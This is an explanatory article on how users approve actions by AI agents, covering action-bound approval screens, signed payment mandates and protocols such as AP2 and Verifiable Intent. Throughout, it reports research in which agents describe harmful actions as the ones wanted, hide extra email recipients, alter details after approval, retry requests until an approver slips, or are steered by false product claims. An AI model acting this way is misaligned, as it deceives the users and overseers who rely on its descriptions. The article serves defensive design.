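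When an action can be undone, the user can judge its result instead of a prediction. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that agents typically work through a task from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the outcome. This is reasonable if the user can reverse the outcome, and most of the time they probably can. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents using its models. Project files, for example, usually have a saved history, so a developer can restore yesterday's version. A company could therefore prompt users only for the few actions that can't be undone, and it would help if those prompts made clear that the action was permanent.

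For actions that users can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown in which they can cancel before the agent proceeds. This avoids another click, but it treats silence as consent, even though the user may be asleep. Undo has a similar weakness because someone has to notice the mistake. The plumber's customer could ask for the extra £4,320 back, but only after spotting it on a bank statement.

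## Approval screens tied to the agent's exact action

Users can't reverse every action, so some approval prompts have to be accurate the first time. Coding agents often write their own approval prompts. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the user then approves the agent's summary, while a different action may run. Weng is concerned with compromised agents, but an uncompromised agent may also write "Pay plumber £480" above a payment of £4,800 by mistake.

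Several designs from 2026 produce the description from the action itself. The most tested is Agent Step-Up (ASU), which Kodathala and colleagues released in October. They say none of its cryptographic parts are new. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) had already described a protocol in which the user's passkey signs a hash of one exact operation and a separate program, the custodian, carries it out. The agent never holds a reusable password or token. This protocol is stricter than ASU in one respect, because each approval also carries the key that unlocks the stored credential, so stealing the custodian's storage isn't enough to get the credential. ASU assumes that its stored credentials are safe. ASU's contribution is a carefully designed approval screen, a computer-checked proof and many measurements.

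### From a payment to a signature

Suppose the agent again adds an extra zero and asks to pay the plumber £4,800 instead of £480. The request goes to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control. The gateway holds the payment credentials, and the agent has only a session token.

1. The gateway puts the request into a standard form. In simplified form, it might look like this:

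```
{"amount":"4800.00","currency":"GBP","payee":"plumber-account","tool":"pay"}
```

The standard fixes the order of the fields and the spacing, so the same payment always produces the same bytes. The full version also records the user, the session and an expiry time, but not the agent's explanation.

2. The gateway computes a digest of those bytes, h = SHA-256(standard form). An amount of "480.00" would give a different digest.

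3. The gateway's policy decides whether to allow the payment, refuse it or ask the user. If it has to ask, it stores the payment and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.

4. The user opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. It shows an approval screen that the gateway has drawn from the stored payment. If the user agrees, their passkey signs a message containing this challenge:

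c = SHA-256(label, h, reference number, random value, g)

The label identifies the message as an ASU approval, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user gives at the same time.

5. The gateway checks the signature, which must include a PIN or biometric check, and keeps it as a receipt. When the agent returns with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored payment. If the agent sends the details again and they differ, nothing runs.

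The signature covers c, c depends on h, and h depends on every detail of the payment. Anyone with the payment record, the receipt and the user's public key can check this chain later without contacting the gateway. Each software step takes only a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the person.

The approval screen lists every recipient in its title, flags recipients the user hasn't dealt with before, and makes hidden characters visible. It keeps names the agent chose separate from the gateway's own labels. It shows the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

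None of this corrects the zero, because the agent added it before the gateway received the request, and the screen has no field for the invoice.

### The proof and its three assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin, the proof tool that Basin and colleagues used for untrusted terminals. Their agent is as hostile as possible: it chooses every request, writes any explanation it likes, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message. The main result is that if an action runs under a particular approval, the person had already approved that action under that approval. It holds for any number of sessions, on three assumptions:

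- The person decides from the trusted fields on the screen, not from the agent's explanation.
- Enrollment is closed, meaning that only the owner of the phone can register the account's first passkey.
- The page displays the same action that it asks the passkey to sign.

They then removed the assumptions one at a time. Each time, Tamarin found a counterexample to the main result, but some guarantees still held.

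| Assumption removed | Did the person approve the action that ran? | Did the user's passkey sign the action that ran? | Can one approval run twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| The person decides from the trusted fields | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Enrollment is closed | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |
| The page displays the action it has signed | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

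Suppose the first assumption fails. The agent's explanation shows "Pay plumber £480", the trusted fields show £4,800, and the customer reads only the explanation before using their fingerprint. The passkey signs a challenge computed from the £4,800 payment. The signature verifies because the check uses only the signed message and the public key, not what the customer read.

The signature can also be valid when the third assumption fails, for a similar reason. A passkey doesn't display its challenge, so a faulty approval page could show the customer one payment and have the passkey produce a valid signature for another. The agent can't cause this by itself, since the page comes from the gateway, but the customer has to rely on whoever runs the gateway.

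If enrollment isn't closed, a signature may verify with a key that belongs to someone else, in which case it isn't evidence of what the account holder did. ASU guards against this by requiring a one-time registration link sent to the user through a separate channel.

A company with an ASU receipt can therefore show an outsider that the customer's passkey signed the amount £4,800, provided it enrolled the customer properly. To show that the customer agreed to £4,800, it also needs evidence about the page and what the customer read. Kodathala and colleagues make this stronger claim only under assumptions about all three: the enrolment, the page and what the customer read.

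The proof covers a model of the design, not the gateway's 5,600 lines of code. It also assumes that the agent can reach the money only through the gateway. An agent that knows the customer's card number could bypass the gateway by paying on a website.

A digest also can't show whether a request's result has changed since the person approved it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, calls this problem "stale consent". Suppose the agent asks to pay "the plumber's outstanding balance", with no figure. The balance is £480 when the customer approves, but the plumber's billing system changes it to £4,800 before the payment runs. The request and its digest are unchanged, so the signature is still valid. The paper proposes a trial run to work out what an action will do, so that the person approves the result. ASU handles part of the problem by settling some details, such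 as a file's exact location, before it computes the digest.

### How much a trusted screen helps

In the experiments, an agent that changed the details after approval or tried to use an approval twice always succeeded when the approval named only the session. It never succeeded against ASU, which ties approval to the exact action.

The screen's value depended much more on who was looking at it. Kodathala and colleagues took 609 pairs of ordinary and harmful tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions while working. In each case, the agent requested the harmful action but described it as the one the user wanted. The table shows how often the harmful action went through.

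| Simulated approver | Screen written by the agent | ASU's screen | ASU's screen without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the screen with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The first approver is a program that compares the entire screen with the one the task should produce. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that no person can check that well, so 3% is a best case. The entire 3% came from actions the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The second approver ignores the trusted fields whenever the agent has written something, so ASU's screen was no improvement for it, even though the screen displayed the facts.

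Removing the explanation solved most of the problem in the simulation. It would probably be a good default for payments, where the payee and the amount matter most. For an unfamiliar request, though, users may want to know why the agent is asking.

Showing only some of the details worked less well in another test, in which the simulated approver missed some differences, as a person might, and the agent described its actions honestly. A screen with only the payee and the amount let through 20% of harmful actions, compared with 6% for the full screen. Dynamic linking suits payments better than agents in general, because most of what matters in an email, such as its text or an extra recipient, isn't a payee or an amount.

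None of these tests involved people, so they don't show where real users fall between 3% and 54%. Other studies suggest that users are far from the best case. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an action's exact details still often approved forbidden requests. Two-thirds of the forbidden requests broke the rules because of something that happened in an earlier step, so a trusted screen might do better with a simple payment. Li and colleagues found that 75% of participants felt confident about recognizing risks from AI, but only 2.7% correctly identified the attack they experienced.

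### Language models as approvers

Because some companies already have a model review an agent's actions, Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models from nine companies. Each model received the user's exact request and one proposed action, which it had to approve or refuse. In each of several runs, the models judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless actions, once from the agent's description and once from ASU's screen.

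In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a second, hidden recipient and didn't mention it when describing the email. All 15 models approved the email when shown that description but refused it when shown the trusted screen.

Overall, the models caught 30% of harmful actions from descriptions and 98% from trusted screens. Every model did better with the screen, and the weakest caught 90%. Unlike the gullible simulated approver, they did just as well when the agent's explanation was on the screen. They caught the fewest, 88%, when the agent replaced a detail with a plausible alternative.

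The models also refused 16% of harmless actions when shown the trusted screen, but none when shown the descriptions. Most of these refusals came from placeholder text, such as "report placeholder", that the researchers had put in messages to avoid using real content. The descriptions didn't mention this text but the screen showed it, and models reasonably objected to sending the boss a placeholder. The models gave the placeholders as their reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the models' success with harmful actions. Even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of harmful actions.

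These results are impressive, but the requests were unusually precise, naming the file, the recipient and even the subject line. If a customer says only "pay the plumber's invoice", a model that hasn't seen the invoice can't check whether £4,800 is the right amount.

Evidence from products is harder to interpret. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through malicious content succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models also resisted nearly all such attempts without the classifier, so this result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect. The effect of review was clearer in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19%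 of the time with no review and about 6% with Auto-review. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

A model's approval is also a different kind of evidence from a person's. It can show that an action is consistent with what the user wrote, but not that the user was present or agreed to anything. The strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, Microsoft's design for action-bound approvals, doesn't accept a model's answer where the rules require a human's.

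### A second device and repeated requests

ASU puts the approval on a phone. To test whether the phone contributes to ASU's success, Kodathala and colleagues showed the same trusted screen on the agent's own computer, with no phone and no signature. The results were identical in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 comparisons from their other experiments. The three exceptions involved standing permissions, which only the phone version offered.

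The phone is still useful. The experiments never compromised the computer's display, so the trusted screen was equally trustworthy in both places. Untrusted-terminal theory explains why a separate device matters when the computer's display may be false. The phone's passkey also provides a receipt that the other version lacks. A company could reasonably skip the phone for minor actions on a well-protected computer, but it would want the phone for a £4,800 payment that it might have to justify later.

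The standing permissions had mixed effects. A user who ticks "allow similar" permits later actions with the same recipient, within limits on amount and number of uses. When an agent tried to use such a permission for a new recipient, the fairly attentive approver's error rate fell from 20% to zero, because the gateway refused automatically. The rate for a careless approver rose from 30% to 70%, because one tick also covered later uses.

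Without limits on repeated requests, an agent that kept sending harmful ones eventually got one past the fairly attentive approver every time. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but the agent still succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions.

The arithmetic explains why. If a person wrongly approves each request with probability p, the chance of at least one mistake in n requests is

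1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a person has a 0.2 probability of wrongly approving each request, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 99.9% for 30 requests and 49% for three. Limiting the number of requests reduces the opportunities for error, but it can't make the person more careful. The percentages in the experiment depend on assumed error rates, so they aren't predictions about people.

Prompting users less often is also only a partial solution. In a simulation where each prompt made users more likely to approve the next one, harmful actions succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway prompted for every action and 62% when it never prompted. Prompting only for amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the harmful actions that still succeeded were ones that no longer triggered a prompt.

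### How current agent software handles approval

Few developers have anything like ASU. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software frameworks developers use to build and run agents. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the ten had no approval feature.

Of the eight approval features whose action binding could be measured, three passed: those in OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's code-execution gate and the software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Google's ADK partly passed. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and one of CrewAI's features, something other than the approver could change what ran after the approval. In five of the features, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on one approval.

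None of the seven features that could be tested for a limit on repeated requests had one, and five of the runtimes let an agent raise 20 requests in a single turn. No runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could check. A typical approval was stored only as "true" in the program's saved data, which a developer could hardly use to prove that anyone had been present.

Even when an approval was tied to the exact action, the screen didn't always show the user what that action was. MCP lets a tool ask the user a question through a form, and the software passes along whatever text the tool supplies. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced the same question, and each ran after the user accepted. MCP's documentation tells developers to handle sensitive requests at a separate web address instead.

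These results describe what developers get by default. A careful team could close several of the gaps, for example by building its own approval screens from the action's data. The audit also doesn't cover the approval steps in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### The Verifiable Action Card

A browser can provide some of the same protection without a gateway or a phone. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a browser for AI agents that intercepts consequential actions, such as submitting a payment form. It reads the form it is about to send, including the recipient, the amount and the destination website, rather than relying on the label of the button the agent is trying to press.

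The browser shows these details on a card in its own interface, where the web page can't change them, and makes "Deny" the default. Just before sending the form, it reads the recipient and amount again and stops if either has changed. This design extends the idea behind Secure Payment Confirmation to actions other than payments, though only as a research prototype.

| | Agent Step-Up | Verifiable Action Card |
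|---|---|---|
| Source of the details | The request sent to the gateway | The form the browser is about to send |
| Where the user sees them | A page on the phone | The browser's own interface |
| How the approval stays tied to the action | The gateway runs the stored action | The browser checks the recipient and amount again |
| Comparison with the user's instruction | Left to the approver | Software looks for matching text |
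| Evidence for an outsider | A passkey signature | No signature, only a log |

Unlike ASU, the card checks the agent's action against the user's instruction. It displays a warning if the user never mentioned an outside recipient or an amount in the form, or if the user asked only for information and the agent tries to submit something. If the customer had typed "pay the plumber £480", the browser would flag the £4,800 payment because that amount wasn't in the instruction.

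Irshad and colleagues tested the browser with five AI models on 13 harmful scenarios and 11 legitimate ones. Harmful actions succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with an ordinary prompt based on the button's label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any approval step.

These results also come from a simulated user that refused every action the card flagged. The 0% therefore shows that the warnings appeared when they should have, not that people would heed them. A program could have applied the same rule and refused the actions without asking a user.

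The absence of wrongly blocked tasks may also not hold in real use, because the legitimate scenarios either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount from the user's instruction. Real instructions are often vaguer. If the customer says "pay the plumber's invoice", the software won't find £480 in the instruction and will flag the correct payment as readily as the wrong one. After a few such warnings, the customer may start ignoring them. Irshad and colleagues plan to replace text matching with a record of where each value came from, which could help if the browser could trace £480 to a genuine invoice.

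The card is reliable only if the browser and the computer are secure. It also can't show information that isn't in the form. For example, if a shop's server works out the price from a product number, the browser may have no amount to read.

### When the exact action isn't enough

Both designs examine one action at a time, so neither would reveal that the report for the auditor contained raw invoice rows.

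The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested gets its facts from a monitor that records how the agent made each file. If the agent copies data from one file to another, the monitor treats the second file as containing material from the first. Before an important action, the monitor compares this history with the user's original restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

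In a test with two small AI models, the monitor worked as an automatic gate with no human approver. It cut the number of runs with a harmful result from 110 to 13 out of 240. Agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks with the gate and 214 without it. The monitor detected 95% of violations that were visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

The gate needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing and the gate blocked every "unknown" case, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. A payment system that checks payments against invoices could likewise ask the customer when it can't find an invoice.

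## Mandates signed in advance: buying when the user is absent

An approval screen only works if someone is there to look at it. A customer who wants a radiator once its price drops, or concert tickets the minute they go on sale, may be asleep when the agent has to buy. The customer can instead sign a mandate beforehand that records what the agent may buy and within what limits. The merchant and the bank then check the purchase against the mandate without asking the customer.

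Google announced a system for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Mandate* that version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added purchases that an agent completes alone. They had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment was available, so the evidence about AP2 mostly concerns its design and sample code.

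### Who signs what

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company can fill several of them. The shopping agent finds products and fills the cart, and the merchant sells the products. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor handles the charge for the merchant. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and agrees to a mandate. It must not use a language model, though the other four roles may, and every check on a mandate must run in ordinary code.

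Each purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider and the processor. A mandate is "closed" if it refers to one finished purchase and "open" if it only sets limits.

If the user is present, the merchant signs a record of the final cart, the trusted surface displays the cart and the payment, and the user agrees, for instance with a fingerprint. The user's agreement produces two closed mandates, which contain the same digest:

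h = SHA-256(the merchant's signed record of the cart)

A payment mandate for one cart is therefore useless for any other. This is action binding, much as in Agent Step-Up.

If the user is going to be absent, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates from the user's request.
2. The trusted surface displays the drafts, the user agrees, and the surface has them signed. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other software can use it.
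3. The user leaves. The agent finds an offer, fills a cart and gets the merchant's signed record of it.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates containing h and signs them with its own key. Another digest ties each closed mandate to its open one.
5. The credential provider checks the signatures and compares the payment with every limit in the open payment mandate. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this purchase.
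6. The merchant compares the cart with every limit in the open checkout mandate and confirms that h matches the latest version of the cart. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.

If the merchant or the credential provider encounters a type of limit it doesn't recognize, it must treat the purchase as failing that limit.

In step 2, the user's wallet can sign with the user's own key, but AP2 also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with the company's key after its app has asked the user. In the sample open mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the signing key is named "agent-provider-key-1". A merchant who receives a mandate signed by the company has the company's word that a user agreed. That may be enough for everyday shopping, but it is weak evidence in a dispute between the customer and that company.

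### Three purchases under one mandate

Suppose the customer wants the white radiator that the plumber sells online for £480. They tell the agent, "Get the white one if it drops to £400 by next Saturday, or chrome if white has sold out. Radiator Depot is fine too." In simplified form, the agent might write:

```
Open checkout mandate
  checkout.line_items          1 of: RAD-WHITE, RAD-CHROME
  checkout.allowed_merchants   plumber-shop, radiator-depot
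  cnf                          the agent's public key
  exp                          12 December 2026, 18:00

Open payment mandate
  payment.amount_range         GBP, max 40000 (in pence)
  payment.allowed_payees       plumber-shop, radiator-depot
  payment.reference            digest of the checkout mandate
  cnf                          the agent's public key
  exp                          12 December 2026, 18:00
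```

AP2 defines only two limits for the *Checkout Mandate*, on items and merchants, but eight for the *Payment Mandate*, including a total budget, permitted cards and how often the agent may pay.

The table shows three purchases the agent might attempt before the mandate expires.

| Purchase | Item and quantity | Price | Shop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten white radiators from the plumber for £4,800 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Refused |
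| One white radiator from Radiator Depot for £385 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Goes through, as the customer wanted |
| One chrome radiator from Radiator Depot for £399, with white in stock at £385 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Goes through, although the customer wanted white |

The mandate works better than an approval screen for the ten radiators because software refuses the order even if nobody notices the mistake. It fails with the chrome radiator because AP2's item limit lists acceptable products without ranking them. The words "if white has sold out" were lost when the agent wrote the mandate.

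Radiator Depot couldn't have spotted the problem either. To protect the customer's privacy, AP2 requires the agent to reveal only the entries needed for each check. The shop would therefore see the entry listing chrome as an acceptable item, but not the entry for white.

The agent might also have chosen chrome because the shop's page falsely claimed that white was out of stock. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested whether such false statements in a product description could steer a shopping agent. They got an agent running on a Google model, from the line that AP2's sample agents use by default, to choose the more expensive of two products in 73.3% of trials. The method worked on all 17 Google models they tried. One of the two models they tried from other companies chose the more expensive product only 1.2% of the time, so training can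 probably help models resist such statements.

AP2's designers expected agents to be manipulated, so their documentation treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". The limits work reasonably well here, since the customer overpays by £14 and gets a radiator in the wrong finish. It would have been much worse with a cap of £4,000.

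### Tests of version 0.2.0

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues ran AP2's checking code on their own computers and tested it with altered purchases. They tried to disguise the amount, direct the money to another payee, and reuse a mandate for a payee or currency it didn't cover. The code rejected every attempt. It stores an amount as a single whole number, so there is no second figure to cancel out the first, and it matches merchants by identifier, not by name.

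The sample approval screen, however, displays the merchant's name, which the merchant chooses, so two merchants with different identifiers could look the same to the user. The sample also doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters. A customer could agree to pay "Radiator Depot" and sign a mandate for another company that uses that name. Kodathala and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the sample, not in the signed mandate. AP2 already requires a trusted surface, but developers often start from samples and could copy the flaw.

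They also found that AP2's budgets depend on the integrator, the developer who builds AP2 into a payment system. A budget is meant to allow a payment only if

amount already spent + this payment ≤ budget

The integrator has to store the amount already spent and supply it for each check. Otherwise, two payments of £300 will both pass under a £400 budget. Leaving the budget out is also risky, because a mandate for up to £400 a month, usable 12 times, allows £4,800 in total.

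An example in AP2's documentation shows another possible source of mismatches. An agent asks a wallet to approve a $150 purchase. The agent writes both the text for the confirmation screen, where the amount is "USD 150.00", and a separate block containing the mandates, where it is 15000 cents. AP2 requires the trusted surface to display the mandate's content, so a well-designed wallet would compare the two blocks or generate the screen from the mandates. A wallet that just displayed the first block could show £480 while the customer signed a mandate for £4,800.

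The units are also inconsistent. The documentation defines the price cap in cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50, presumably in dollars. If an agent writes 40000 to mean £400 and a bank reads that figure as pounds, the cap becomes £40,000. The documentation doesn't specify the unit for budgets.

Louck and colleagues noticed that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates with no limits, and that the checking code reports no violations when the list of limits is empty. This matters less if the user sees the final cart. But a developer who adapted that sample for unattended shopping could create a valid mandate that places no limits on the agent.

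### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 and designed it to work with AP2. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a single tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity, the instructions they gave the agent, and the resulting transaction. The consumer completes a biometric check before the agent can buy anything.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the summary published with the draft specification, describes three layers of signatures:

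- The credential provider signs a record that connects the user's identity and card to a key on the user's device. It lasts about a year.
- The user's device signs either a final purchase, valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits for an agent, valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.
- If the user set limits, the agent signs the final purchase, in two parts that last about five minutes. The payment part goes to the card network and the checkout part to the merchant, and a shared digest connects them.

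Anyone entitled to see the relevant parts can trace the purchase back through the agent to the user's device. This trail is better evidence that the user agreed than an AP2 mandate signed by the agent's supplier. But the biometric check happens when the user sets the limits, so with a 30-day mandate, the check may be a month old when the agent buys something.

The draft also distinguishes the amount, payee and merchant, which software can enforce, from the product's name, brand, colour and size, which only provide "informational context". If the customer asked for a white radiator, the record could include the colour, but software would not be able to enforce it. The recorded colour could still help the customer in a dispute.

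### FIDO, EMVCo and Visa

In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance. The Alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using them to develop specifications for purchases by agents. The new Agentic Authentication group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions more generally. The Alliance called the two contributions an "initial foundation" for its members to review and develop, so contributing them did not make either one a finished FIDO standard.

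EMVCo, the standards body owned by the major card networks, has a smaller part in these designs. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, by Mastercard's chief digital officer (Fourez, 2026), lists EMVCo's specifications among those that Verifiable Intent builds on. In AP2's example of a wallet request, the wallet identifies the card with a credential of type "com.emvco.dpc". AP2's mandates, rather than this credential, contain the limits on the agent.

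Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant identify the agent making a request, according to Pico (2026) in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*. The agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature with a published key. This could help a shop distinguish a known shopping agent from an impostor, but it isn't evidence of what the user asked the agent to buy.

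| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the merchant can check | Whether the purchase fits the limits | Whether the purchase traces back to the user's device and fits the limits | Which agent sent the request |
| Who signs for an unattended purchase | The user's wallet or the agent's supplier, then the agent | The credential provider, the user's device, then the agent | The agent |
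| What it shows about the chrome radiator | Chrome was an acceptable item | The price and the shop were acceptable, and the record may include the colour requested | A known agent ordered it |

### Who turns the user's words into limits?

In AP2, the shopping agent drafts both mandates after it has worked out what the user wants. The specification treats how it does this as out of scope. The documentation requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy, and the user must confirm this before leaving. A language model therefore interprets the request, and the user has to catch any mistakes.

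This is similar to an ordinary approval, but the timing is better because the user has just made the request and probably still remembers the price. They also have only one mandate to read, whereas someone working with a coding agent may face dozens of prompts.

The disadvantage is that a mistake in a limit can stay hidden. If the agent writes a cap of £4,000 and then buys the white radiator for £385, the customer has no reason to look at the mandate again. Under a mandate that allows repeat purchases, the wrong cap would still apply to the next purchase. The merchant and the bank can't correct it, because they only compare purchases with the limits they receive. Aviv and colleagues require verifiers to enforce the limits, but state that this requirement "does not assume that the encoded constraints faithfully represent the user's intent".

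A trusted surface could help by showing the user's original words beside the limits. The customer would see "£400" next to a cap of £4,000, and might notice that the mandate omits the condition "if white has sold out". Software could also flag any number that doesn't appear in the request, as the Verifiable Action Card does.

It would be worth keeping the user's own words in the signed record too. In the earlier version of AP2 that Louck and colleagues describe, the user signs a free-form goal, such as a particular running shoe in size 10. None of the limits defined in version 0.2 contains the user's wording. Google has good reason to be cautious, since it treats people's conversations with agents as sensitive in its documentation. But AP2 can already hide parts of a mandate from parties that don't need them, so it could keep the request hidden unless there was a dispute.

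### Proof of intent, or of agreement to limits?

AP2's documentation promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" as the answer to agents that misunderstand or invent things. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) similarly writes that a blockchain design guarantees that payments "reflect genuine user intent" by checking them against signed mandates. He later concedes that an agent "could still act within its allowed scope in undesirable ways" and recommends careful mandate design.

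That concession applies to the chrome radiator, and it is hard to reconcile with a guarantee about intent. Bhatia and Neuman, who argue that nobody can verify what a user wants, object to the name Verifiable Intent for this reason. Pico makes a similar point about agents that buy badly while staying within their limits, although the article promotes a product that scores how trustworthy agents are.

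A mandate's limits can permit many different purchases. The radiator mandate permits two models from two shops at any price from 1p to £400, or 160,000 combinations. The customer agreed to all of them in the sense that matters to a merchant, but wanted only a few. A narrower mandate is better evidence of what the user wants because it permits fewer unwanted purchases.

A mandate can also go out of date. Suppose the customer finds a second-hand radiator on Tuesday and forgets about the agent. On Wednesday, the agent buys a white one for £385, exactly as instructed. The mandate accurately records what the customer wanted when they signed it, but they may no longer want it. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time, notifications when the agent acts, and a way for users to manage active mandates. Its sample mandates last an hour, but an agent waiting for a sale may need one that lasts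 weeks.

Even so, a mandate can be better evidence than a tap on an approval screen, because the customer chose the £400 limit before the agent had a purchase to propose. Fourez's description of Verifiable Intent as "cryptographic proof of authorization" is therefore more defensible than the product's name, if the user understood the limits. Whether a bank must accept the mandate as authorization is a separate question of payment law.

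AP2 goes too far when it says that verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". These records show which data someone signed, which can differ from what the user saw, as in the sample screen's handling of merchant names.

### How narrow should the limits be?

The safest radiator mandate would name one model, one shop and one day. The agent would then do little more than watch the price. A mandate for "any radiator under £400" would let the agent compare hundreds of products, but also buy one that doesn't fit the wall.

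The difficulty is greater for wishes that don't correspond to a product code. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, bought as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The standard limits can handle the quantity and the price, but "close to the main stage" would need either the right ticket codes in advance or a new type of limit, such as a maximum row number. AP2 lets developers define new types, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognize one can't approve the purchase. The user may then have to return and confirm, and the tickets may be gone by then.

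A looser mandate would avoid the interruption by letting the agent judge which seats are close enough. That may be sensible for a cheap concert, but for $1,000 many users would probably prefer to be asked. The people who set rules in advance in Yan's study also mostly chose to be asked.

### When the agent should ask again

AP2 can bring the user back before an unattended purchase goes through. If a merchant or credential provider can't confirm that the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error, and the user can then approve the final cart directly. A merchant can also require confirmation if it isn't sure what the user wants, such as when the request doesn't name a specific product. Any party can request an extra check through existing card security systems.

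None of this would necessarily help with the chrome radiator. The purchase meets every limit, and Radiator Depot has little reason to interrupt a sale.

Louck and colleagues propose software that ties each request for payment details to the shopping session that made it, compares the cart with the product listing the agent saw, and asks the user to confirm any spending that the signed request didn't authorize. The session check blocked attempts to fetch another user's payment details, and the cart check blocked altered carts, both with no false alarms. Neither check can stop a false claim from leading the agent to choose a genuine but more expensive product, because the cart still matches the listing. In that case, the software can only ask the user about the extra spending. Stating a budget removes those questions, but the chrome radiator's £399 price is within the customer's £400 cap, so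 the software probably wouldn't ask about it.

The agent is better placed to ask because it knows that chrome was the second choice. It should get confirmation when a purchase depends on a condition that the mandate can't express, especially if the only evidence for that condition comes from the seller. It should also ask before buying something expensive that the customer can't return. A message such as "White seems to have sold out. Buy chrome for £399?" would take the customer a few seconds to answer, although the customer would be relying on the agent's information about the stock. A manipulated agent may not ask, so the price cap is still necessary.

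If the user doesn't reply about a discounted purchase, the agent can let the mandate expire, and the user loses only the discount. With concert tickets, the user may end up with none, so the agent should ask before the sale opens whether they would rather have distant seats or no seats.
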